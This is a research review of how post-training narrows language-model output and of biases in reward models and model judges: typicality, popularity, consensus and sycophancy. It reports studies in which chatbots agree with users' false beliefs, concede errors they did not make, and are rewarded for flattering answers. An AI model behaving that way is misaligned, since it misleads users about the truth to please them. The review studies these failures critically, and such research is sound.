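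In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reach a different conclusion. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, using four models in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later training stages made them only slightly more similar.

The training data may explain much of the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same types of training with different data. The "Think" version was fine-tuned on data from two other language models that wrote out their reasoning, while the "Instruct" version learned from a broader mixture. The table below shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, with Zephyr's figures converted to the same form.

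| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Zephyr (*The Alignment Tax*) | 93% | 86% | not used |

The Zephyr figures count groups of answers, while the Olmo 3 figures measure differences in meaning, so the two are not directly comparable. Within the Olmo 3 rows, DPO removed little variety from Think, whose answers had already converged, and much more from Instruct. A third set of Olmo 3 models went straight to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO, and kept 93% of the base model's variety.

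*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same family, lost diversity at every stage. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Tülu 3, diversity also fell during both fine-tuning and DPO, from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO.

Fine-tuning does not have to reduce variety. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 started from the Think model, which had already been fine-tuned, and typically recovered 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small chatbots on people's answers to social surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same chatbot matched more often than two people's answers did, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often in three of the four chatbots. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate.

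Some loss of variety is welcome, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers, which accounted for about 83% of the lost variety on a test of following instructions but only 38% on one set of programming problems.

### Other routes to the same favourite

Fine-tuning can bring out a base model's tendency to favour certain metaphors before it is trained on any preference labels. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics. The model still had a favourite metaphor for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

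They then added one example that read "Time is a sandwich", followed by an explanation. The model did not adopt the metaphor and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It began using the sandwich metaphor only after the example was repeated five to seven times. By contrast, a single extra example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly amplifies phrases the model already favours, although they found that how often a phrase appears in the training text doesn't by itself predict whether the model will favour it.

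Training on preference labels can also make a model's wording less varied even when raters don't prefer typical text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of raters who have no strong preference between two synonyms. Strong optimisation could still make a chatbot use one of them almost every time.

Xiao and colleagues call this amplification of majority preferences "preference collapse". Its predictions differ from those of typicality bias when raters slightly prefer the less typical of two answers, because amplification should then make that answer more common. Typicality bias is an average tendency in the labels, so it allows such exceptions but cannot explain them. Researchers could look for such pairs and check which answer becomes more common during training.

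Typicality bias may contribute to the loss of variety during preference training, but models can also lose variety before that stage and for other reasons. A model that has become repetitive is therefore poor evidence of biased labels.

### Do model judges share the taste?

Model judges often supply preference labels in place of people, so their bias towards predictable text could enter a reward model. Research on this began with judges' preference for their own writing, which, according to Nik Khah and Bahreini, Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024. Wataoka and colleagues offered an explanation the same year. They found that judges give higher scores than human raters do to text with low *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. A judge's own writing has low perplexity for that judge, so a preference for predictable text can look like a preference for its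 own writing.

Later, Li and colleagues (2025) found that judges also favour answers from models related to them, and Tutone and colleagues (2026) found that a judge preferred typical AI style to the less predictable style of human stories. Wataoka and colleagues' result is the most relevant here because its comparison of judges' scores with human scores suggests that judges add to whatever typicality bias people already have.

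Zhang and colleagues' data do not clearly show such a difference. Base models favoured the preferred answer in 58–60% of pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, and in 56–61% of pairs from human ratings in HelpSteer's successor. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so this is only a rough comparison.

Studies of fully trained judges can't show whether preference training created their taste, so Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of training. At every stage, the model wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

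The writing became more predictable after training in both model families. The researchers measured each story's *surprise*, its average negative log-likelihood per token, under the other family's base model, so that no model scored its own family's stories. Surprise fell by 7–9% for OLMo-2's stories and 24–25% for Zephyr's, with nearly all of the drop occurring during supervised fine-tuning.

Each judge was shown two stories and asked which was better. Its preference was measured from the probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B", averaged over both display orders and adjusted for length. On an average pair, OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points, and the fully trained model by about 2.8. Zephyr slightly favoured the less predictable story, and did so more strongly after DPO.

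The study is small, so the true change could be larger. The researchers calculated a 95% upper bound on how far training had moved each judge towards predictable stories, and the highest was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. A preference as strong as the one estimated from HelpSteer would shift choices by about 6 points on an average pair, so these judges probably did not learn one that strong from their training. However, people may judge stories differently from the answers in HelpSteer.

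The direction of any change is also uncertain because each pair compared stories from two different training stages. Models from later stages wrote more predictable stories, so the researchers could not separate a preference for more or less predictable writing from a preference for earlier or later models' stories.

### When judges stop recognising a story

Before interpreting the judges' preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that the judges could do the task. Each judge compared 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order, and passed if it chose the intact story at least 80% of the time.

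| Judge | Intact story is "better" | Intact story is "more creative" |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after fine-tuning | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after fine-tuning | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better, but only the two base models passed when asked which was more creative. The five trained models all failed, and most of them tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's fine-tuned model instead confidently chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers suspect it took "creative" to mean merely "unusual".

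This failure can mislead anyone measuring a penalty on unfamiliar text, because a judge that rewards scrambled words would appear to have no such penalty but would be useless for recognising good original work. Even with the word "better", the judges chose the relevant story over one that answered a different prompt only 50–70% of the time.

The results for prompted judges don't show what a reward model would learn from the same labels. Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-labelled dataset in which base models favoured the preferred answer 58–60% of the time. But DPO trains a model to write answers, not to compare them, so a bias in the labels could affect the answers Zephyr writes without affecting its replies as a judge. A more direct test would be to repeat the HelpSteer analysis with a reward model's scores in place of people's helpfulness ratings, adding controls for length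 and clarity.

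## Do reward models mark down truths that contradict common belief?

No published study seems to have measured this directly in a reward model, which would require varying truth and familiarity separately, as in the example of the berries. The 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* would be a good place to start because they invite popular falsehoods, but nobody seems to have published reward-model scores on them for prompts in which the user states no view. Sharma and colleagues took about 75 misconceptions and conspiracy theories from the benchmark, but the users in their prompts voice these beliefs, so sycophancy could explain the results.

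The available evidence is one very small test of reward models on familiar but wrong answers, a study of how they score single words, and larger studies of language models that answer questions or grade other models' answers.

### Twelve examples of familiar knowledge

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, looked for kinds of wrong answer that fool model judges. They collected cases in which judges had chosen the worse of two answers, guessed why, and tested their guesses on more examples. One of the six biases they identified is *familiar knowledge bias*, a preference for an answer that contains a well-known fact or phrase over one that does what the prompt asks. To take an invented example, if a user asked for a new ending to "The early bird catches..." that warns against getting up early, a judge with this bias would prefer "the worm".

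Their test set has 80 examples, 12 of which concern familiar knowledge. They ran it on four public reward models and on a version of one of them, FsfairX, that they had trained further to resist such biases. The table shows how often each reward model scored the better answer higher.

| What makes the wrong answer attractive | Examples | Eurus 7B | RM-Mistral 7B | Starling 34B | FsfairX 8B | FsfairX, retrained |
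|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greater length | 17 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 41% | 82% |
| Specific details or citations | 14 | 71% | 100% | 57% | 100% | 93% |
| It discusses a text the user forgot to include | 13 | 85% | 69% | 85% | 54% | 46% |
| It continues the user's text | 12 | 67% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| It obeys an instruction inside the user's text | 12 | 67% | 58% | 42% | 58% | 83% |
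| Familiar knowledge | 12 | 33% | 92% | 50% | 92% | 58% |

RM-Mistral and the original FsfairX each got 11 of the 12 familiar-knowledge examples right. Random guessing would do that well only about 0.3% of the time, so these models clearly did not often score familiar answers above correct ones. Eurus got only four right, but random guessing would do that badly 19% of the time. Retraining FsfairX improved its total score but lowered its familiar-knowledge score from 11 to 7, a drop that could easily be chance.

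Even a larger version of this test would not measure consensus bias, because a familiar answer in it is wrong for ignoring the user's instruction, and the familiar knowledge itself may be true. Park and colleagues also chose many of the examples because judges had failed on similar ones, so the scores exaggerate how often reward models would make such mistakes in ordinary use.

There is better evidence that reward models favor familiar words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models overvalued words that are common in ordinary text, which the researchers compare to the mere exposure effect in people. This supports a typicality bias in reward models themselves, at least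 for one-word answers, but it can't show a consensus bias, because the question has no correct answer that a popular belief could contradict.

### When the wrong answer is more famous

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) varied how famous the wrong answers were while keeping the question and the right answer fixed. Its benchmark, PopMCQ, tests models that answer multiple-choice questions, not models that score answers. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

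GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question. The researchers measured each answer's fame by its Wikipedia page views and used fixed rules to choose three of the wrong answers for each condition. In the baseline, the three were random. In the "popular trap", all three were more famous than the right answer, and in the "reverse control", all three were less famous. In the "direct contest", one was very famous and two were moderately famous.

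The researchers tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and a few commercial and reasoning models on some of the conditions. These are some of the accuracies on 874 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions take several steps to answer:

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Direct contest | Reverse control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
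| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | not tested | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | not tested | 64.6% |

Llama-3-8B got about five more questions right in the popular trap than in the baseline, and two of the other three open models in the table also improved. If these models were strongly biased toward famous names, their accuracy should have fallen. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name may have so little to do with the question that a model can easily rule it out. That is plausible, but it would mean that the trap changes both the fame and the relevance of the wrong answers.

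Two comparisons suggest that famous wrong answers slightly mislead some models. The direct contest lowered the four open models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points, and the trap lowered the accuracy of two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 6 to 7 points. Both commercial models did slightly better than the baseline when the wrong answers were obscure.

The paper's headline figures suggest a much larger effect. In the trap condition, DeepSeek-V2-Lite shows a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the fame of the option it chose. But every wrong option in this condition is more famous than the right one, so any mistake, whatever its cause, counts as choosing a more famous answer. If every right answer in the whole test were less famous than every wrong one, with no ties, random guessing would produce a correlation of about −0.75. The correlation differs between models,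 so the design doesn't fully determine it, but it would be strongly negative even for a model that ignored fame.

The same problem affects a check that the researchers ran to rule out ignorance. Five models first answered the questions without seeing any options, and the researchers kept the questions that each had answered correctly. When the models got these questions wrong in the trap, they chose an option more famous than the correct answer 99.8% of the time, but the trap's design should make that figure 100%.

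The models' score of 52% on these questions when the wrong answers were famous is more striking, because they had answered all of them correctly on their own. But we can't attribute the drop to fame without their scores on the same questions with obscure wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B got 33.5% right on the questions it had answered correctly on its own and 33.6% on all of them, which suggests that it had trouble with the multiple-choice format itself.

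Abdallah and colleagues also report that, of the questions the 22 models missed in the trap, they answered about 29% correctly in the reverse control. This doesn't prove that fame changed their answers. Each of the four open models in the table was slightly more accurate in the trap than in the reverse control, so at least as many of their answers must have been wrong in the reverse control but right in the trap.

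Another of their measures, the share of choices that fall in the more famous half of the options, is hard to interpret. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the trap, this share was 50.5% and accuracy was 58.7%. The right answer there is always the least famous option, so the two figures should not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 109%. Either the researchers calculated the measure differently from how they describe it or one of the figures is wrong.

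### Surprising, rare and recent facts

A truth can be unfamiliar because few people have heard of it or because it contradicts what they would expect, and these may have different effects. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings about the effects of policies, some of them counter-intuitive. One finding was that fining parents who collected their children late from day care made more parents late. The models got this right only 39% of the time, although the experiment is one of the most widely cited in behavioural economics.

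Across all the cases, the number of citations made no significant difference to accuracy, but the models did worse on counter-intuitive findings. Asking them to reason step by step multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about 17 on intuitive findings, but by only about 5 on counter-intuitive ones. If reward models behaved similarly, they might score truths that sound wrong too low, even well-known ones, without marking down obscure truths that sound right.

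The closest thing to a reward-model result on rare facts comes from *Beyond Math and Code* (2026). It trained models with a reward based on how often things appear together in a large collection of text, so the reward contains no human preferences. Questions about people, places and other subjects were split into four groups by the subject's popularity. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose in every group, and it rose most for the most popular subjects, where text was plentiful. The gains were 12.3 percentage points for the most popular group, 7.0 for the least popular, and 5.2 and 7.6 for the two in between.

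Reward models can also misjudge recent facts simply because their training data doesn't include them. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models became much worse at checking claims about events after their training cutoff. A fair test of reward models on recent findings therefore has to put the evidence in the prompt.

### When judges reject the answer key

Studies of model judges have run tests similar to adding evidence. Developers often give a judge a question, the correct answer and a chatbot's reply, and ask only whether the reply matches the answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer with a false one and checked whether 13 judges would still follow the instructions. The judges graded two replies to each question, one matching the original answer and one matching the false answer.

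When the answer key was replaced with a random false answer of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that marked every reply wrong would score 50%. Across the judges, most of the drop came from rejecting replies that matched the false key. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. In a check of 50 examples, *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when grading.

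These judges did not follow their instructions, but their judgments were factually correct. The experiment shows that what a model learned in training can outweigh its prompt, which would be a serious fault only where the model had learned something false. The judges followed the false key less when it concerned a fact that never changes than when it concerned one that changes often. They also followed it less when the false answer was a very famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous answers would predict.

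One of Lee and colleagues' comparisons comes closer to the case of an unfamiliar truth. They took questions on which a judge's answer differed from the dataset's, presumably because the judge was wrong. The judge then graded replies twice, once with the dataset's answer as the key and once with its own. Its accuracy was almost the same both times. The researchers conclude that judges work well when the key agrees with their existing knowledge. But the result also means that judges followed a key that contradicted their own answers about as well as one that agreed with them. Perhaps their confidence in those answers was low. A popular misconception could be harder to correct, because it may appear thousands of times in a model's training data and leave the model highly confident in it.

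Lee and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-4o follow the key. A more forceful instruction reduced the drop on science questions from 49 points to 34, while asking the judge to reason step by step increased it to 66. Reasoning helped when the false answers were plausible, but when the key looks absurd, it may give a judge more opportunity to rely on prior knowledge.

### Do judges undervalue new research ideas?

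Model judges seem, if anything, to overrate the novelty of ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced a benchmark of research ideas that experts had scored from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly novel"). The judges it tested also received descriptions of related work, but they very rarely called an idea "not novel" and usually found something new even when the experts had found nothing new. They also avoided the top score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same tendency to score near the middle of the scale in newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

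A judge that avoids extreme scores will undervalue the most original ideas and overvalue the least original ones. The undervaluing alone looks a little like a novelty penalty, but the two errors together are more likely to come from caution about extreme scores.

Model judges can also mistake the conventional phrases of a research proposal for originality. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that model judges rated research questions written by language models as highly novel, while experts found that many of the questions imitated the form of a research gap but were not very original. In 50 comparisons of how non-obvious the questions were, two experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but an expert and a model judge agreed as little as 22% of the time.

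These scores may also depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. According to *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), small prompt changes can substantially affect how accurately judges assess novelty, especially when some of the ideas come from language models.

None of this shows whether a reward model would give a new idea a low score. The judges had explicit instructions to rate novelty, and a judge can rate a theory as highly novel but still think it is false. Raters who produce preference labels usually have no such instructions, so a reward model trained on their choices may reward novelty, penalize it, or do neither.

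### Popular answers and correct answers

Preference labels would not teach reward models to mark down truths that contradict common belief if people nearly always preferred the correct answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the voting site of that name, gives a rough idea of how often they don't. The researchers had graduate students fact-check a random sample of 160 comparisons, using search engines and without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. The students agreed with the site's voters in 72% to 83% of cases, and with one another 5 to 10 percentage points more often. The researchers attribute most of that gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

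About 5% to 10% of those votes may therefore have been wrong for factual reasons. This is a rough estimate from a small sample of chatbots that are now old. It also combines voters who believed something false with voters who didn't notice an error, and only the first group would give the labels a consensus bias.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), published in September, gives the scores of 21 reward models and judges on both halves of PPE, the benchmark of human votes and verifiable answers by Frick and colleagues. These are some of them:

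| Reward model or judge | Agrees with human votes | Identifies the correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Nemotron Reward (70B) | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 63.1% | 61.1% |
| FsfairX, retrained by Park and colleagues | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 61.8% | 56.4% |

The two columns come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often popularity and truth conflict. Skywork-Reward-V2 leads the full list on both measures, which suggests that much of the variation between reward models comes from general ability. The two versions of FsfairX make a better comparison because they differ only in that one had extra training, which raised its correctness score by 3.0 points and lowered its agreement with voters by 3.9. A developer who relied on human votes alone would have rejected that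 training, even though it made the reward model better at recognising correct answers.

The scores also show that reward models can miss many mistakes. On JudgeBench, another test of correctness, Skywork-Reward-V2 chooses the right answer 73.4% of the time, and no other model listed exceeds 66%. Some of these failures could involve popular falsehoods, but much of the test covers mathematics, code and reasoning, where common belief hardly matters.

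RM-Bench is more promising for this purpose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes it as pairs of answers in a similar style that may differ by only a few words, with a factual error in one of them. Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 82.6% right, and most other reward models get between 65% and 75%. Researchers could ask people which of the errors they believe, then check whether reward models fail more often on the widely believed ones. This would require no new training, but RM-Bench may not contain enough of these errors.

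Factual benchmarks can also hide a reward model's bias toward common belief. For its factual examples, *RewardBench 2* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort answers into accurate and inaccurate ones and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to check the result, then dropped the roughly 30% of examples on which the two models disagreed. This removes many labelling mistakes, but not those that both models make. If GPT-4o and Claude shared a misconception, a reward model that shared it too would score higher on the benchmark.

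They also found that reward models were good at spotting errors that a chatbot had been told to make, and worse at spotting errors that chatbots made naturally. A popular misconception is a natural error, so tests that rely on deliberately inserted mistakes may make reward models look more reliable than they are.

### Pretraining or preference labels?

The evidence shows that reward models favor common words and that some do poorly on a handful of examples involving familiar knowledge. Researchers have observed the tendency towards famous wrong answers and the difficulty with counter-intuitive findings only in models that answer questions. But a reward model normally starts out as one of those models, so it could have the same weaknesses before any training on preference labels.

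Pretraining, when a base model learns to continue text, is more likely to be the main source of the misconceptions that models repeat. In 2021, *TruthfulQA* found that the best model it tested, GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and that larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so the misconceptions it repeated came from its training text rather than from raters.

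A reward model can keep biases from the language model it is built on, even after preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from the Llama and Gemma families of language models, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models already showed the same difference.

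In one run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. The researchers needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it, and even that much data did not close a similar gap between reward models built on a third family, Qwen, and those built on either of the other two.

This experiment concerns values, and training may remove a mistaken belief from a reward model more easily than a preference for "freedom" over "love". It is also poorly suited to detecting consensus bias. Llama's and Gemma's training data presumably both include the false claim that the Sahara is the largest desert on Earth, so comparing the two models would miss any bias they share.

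The small number of labels is another reason to suspect pretraining. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons covers only a small fraction of misconceptions, and few of those more than once or twice. For the rest, a reward model has to rely on what its base model learned. The labels can still influence how it uses that knowledge. If raters usually choose the true answer, the reward model can learn to reward whatever its base model represents as true, but if they usually choose the answer that sounds plausible, it may learn to reward that instead, even on subjects that no rater saw.

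The few direct comparisons give no sign that preference training worsens this bias. Zephyr, which had preference training, and Mistral-7B, the model it came from, both have a correlation of −0.87 in the popular trap, but this is weak evidence because the test's design produces most of that correlation. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that models became less accurate on TruthfulQA over the whole course of training, and that supervised fine-tuning contributed more to the decline than the preference stage. When Park and colleagues trained a Llama model to judge answers, using 268,000 preference examples, its score on familiar knowledge rose from 58% to 75%. That is only four more correct judgments out of 24 (12 examples, each shown in both orders), and the model also got better at judging most other things.

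## Do labels and reward models favour agreement with the user?

Raters choose the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The tendency varies between datasets, and much of it comes from conversations in which the user was right. It is less clear that reward models exaggerate this tendency.

The claim that human feedback makes chatbots sycophantic owes much to Sharma and colleagues, who first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made on 98% of questions. The developers had trained all five chatbots on human feedback, so the researchers then examined the feedback itself.

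### What predicts a rater's choice?

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted which answer the rater had chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are similar, and each α is that feature's weight in the regression. In effect, this is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. It predicted 71.3% of choices in a separate set of pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

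Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted the raters' choices, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted them better. The raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Optimisation can enlarge an effect of 6 points. If a reward model learned a 56% preference for agreement, a chatbot that initially agreed half the time would agree 77% of the time after being optimised against that model with a KL coefficient of 0.2.

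The regression does not separate respecting a user's preferences from endorsing their false beliefs. GPT-4 judged which answer "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs explicitly stated by the human", and a similar question covered views the user only implied. If a user says they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a recipe without meat agrees better with their stated preference, and raters should choose it. The regression counts that choice as evidence of the same tendency as choosing an answer that humours a conspiracy theorist. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps, but only as far as GPT-4 could tell which answer was true.

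### Choosing among 32 answers

Sharma and colleagues next examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. A version of Claude 1.3 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers used best-of-N sampling to pick one. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising an argument more because the user liked it, giving a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, such as crediting John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath.

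For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" version of the same reward model by adding a short exchange before each conversation. In it, the user asks for an accurate and honest response that ignores the user's opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees to give one.

The ordinary reward model consistently picked more sycophantic answers than the version with the added exchange, in which the user asks for honesty. Still, picking the best of more answers with the ordinary reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy, the wrong answers and the poem mistakes, so for these it was better than choosing an answer at random. Because the two versions share all their parameters, missing knowledge can't fully explain the difference between them. The reward model had some relevant knowledge that it didn't fully use unless the user had asked for honesty.

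During reinforcement learning, however, biased praise and poem mistakes both became more common as Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model. The same reward model therefore reduced poem mistakes in one setting and increased them in another, so its effect must also depend on the starting model, the prompts or the method of optimisation. In an older model trained against a different reward model, biased praise and wrong answers increased, and poem mistakes showed no clear trend. The chatbots were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have been the only cause.

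### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from *TruthfulQA* and a podcast on health myths. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The Claude 2 reward model scored a sycophantic paragraph that argued for the misconception, a bare correction such as "That seems wrong to me", and a correction that explained the mistake.

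The sycophantic paragraph scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. A reward model that scored only length and detail would produce the same result, so this alone doesn't show a preference for agreement. The sycophantic paragraph usually scored lower than the fuller correction, but it scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest group of misconceptions.

The second comparison wasn't quite fair either, because another reward model had picked each sycophantic paragraph as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the fuller corrections weren't selected this way. The hardest group also contains only about 33 misconceptions, so the true figure could easily be 17 points higher or lower.

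Ignorance could also explain part of the 45%. The researchers ranked misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true, and the hardest group contains those it rated highest. One is that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Another, "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", is at least arguable, and the researchers warn that some of their misconceptions may be true.

Five crowdworkers judged each pair of a sycophantic paragraph and a fuller correction, making 1,330 comparisons in total. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were not the users in the prompts, and they were told not to look anything up. Their errors therefore probably came less from flattery than from the difficulty of telling a persuasive falsehood from the truth without checking.

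Another test gives a better idea of how often the reward model scores a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. Claude 1.3, instructed to be sycophantic, wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, though some of them refuted the misconception anyway. A perfect reward model, which always picks a truthful answer if one exists, would have picked a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model did so for about 75%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

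The researchers did not score the same answers after a neutral question, so we can't tell how much of this is sycophancy.

### When agreement is the right answer

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so in their study of preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check whether the user's claim was valid and then assess the answer.

The grader first labelled each of the user's claims. In the researchers' examples, "The Earth orbits the Sun" is valid, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported and "Remote work is more productive" is contested. Three more labels cover claims that are partly valid, claims that rest on faith or values, and private experiences that nobody else can verify. The grader then scored the chatbot's answer on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge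 (0) to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules combine the label and the score, so endorsing the Great Wall claim counts as inappropriate agreement, but endorsing the Earth claim does not.

To check the method, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, and the grader matched the majority label on 275. In all 24 errors, the grader marked agreement as inappropriate when most of the researchers considered it acceptable, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is.

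The researchers applied the grader to 41,783 items from three preference datasets. The table compares the answers raters chose with those they rejected.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

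Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In the remaining comparisons, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Two other graders also found that Community Alignment had the smallest gap.

The gaps look different once the user's claims are sorted by validity and subject:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
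|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF fairly well, where the gap shrinks from about 15 points for valid claims to 3.4 for invalid moral ones, but it describes Chatbot Arena poorly, where the gap is largest for invalid moral claims. The researchers' main breakdown has no row for invalid factual claims, which would be the most useful to compare with Sharma and colleagues' misconceptions.

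The datasets also differ in how the gap changes with the stakes of the user's claim. In Chatbot Arena, it rises from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it falls from 12.5 to 2.9. This is only a guess, but a rater who imagines being the user, as in HH-RLHF, may become more careful when a mistake would be serious, while someone voting on an answer to their own question may want reassurance.

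Labels that favour agreement only when the user is right could still teach a reward model to favour sycophancy. Suppose that users' claims are true 80% of the time and that raters always choose the accurate answer. If one answer in each pair agrees with the user and the other disagrees, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model that can check the claims may learn to reward accuracy, but one that can't will learn to add about 1.4 points to any answer that agrees with the user, including when the claim is among the 20% that are false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that labels teach such a broad association, but they did not test it by training a reward model on the labels.

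### Agreement from rubrics and user profiles

Developers who use model judges can also reward agreement without intending to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

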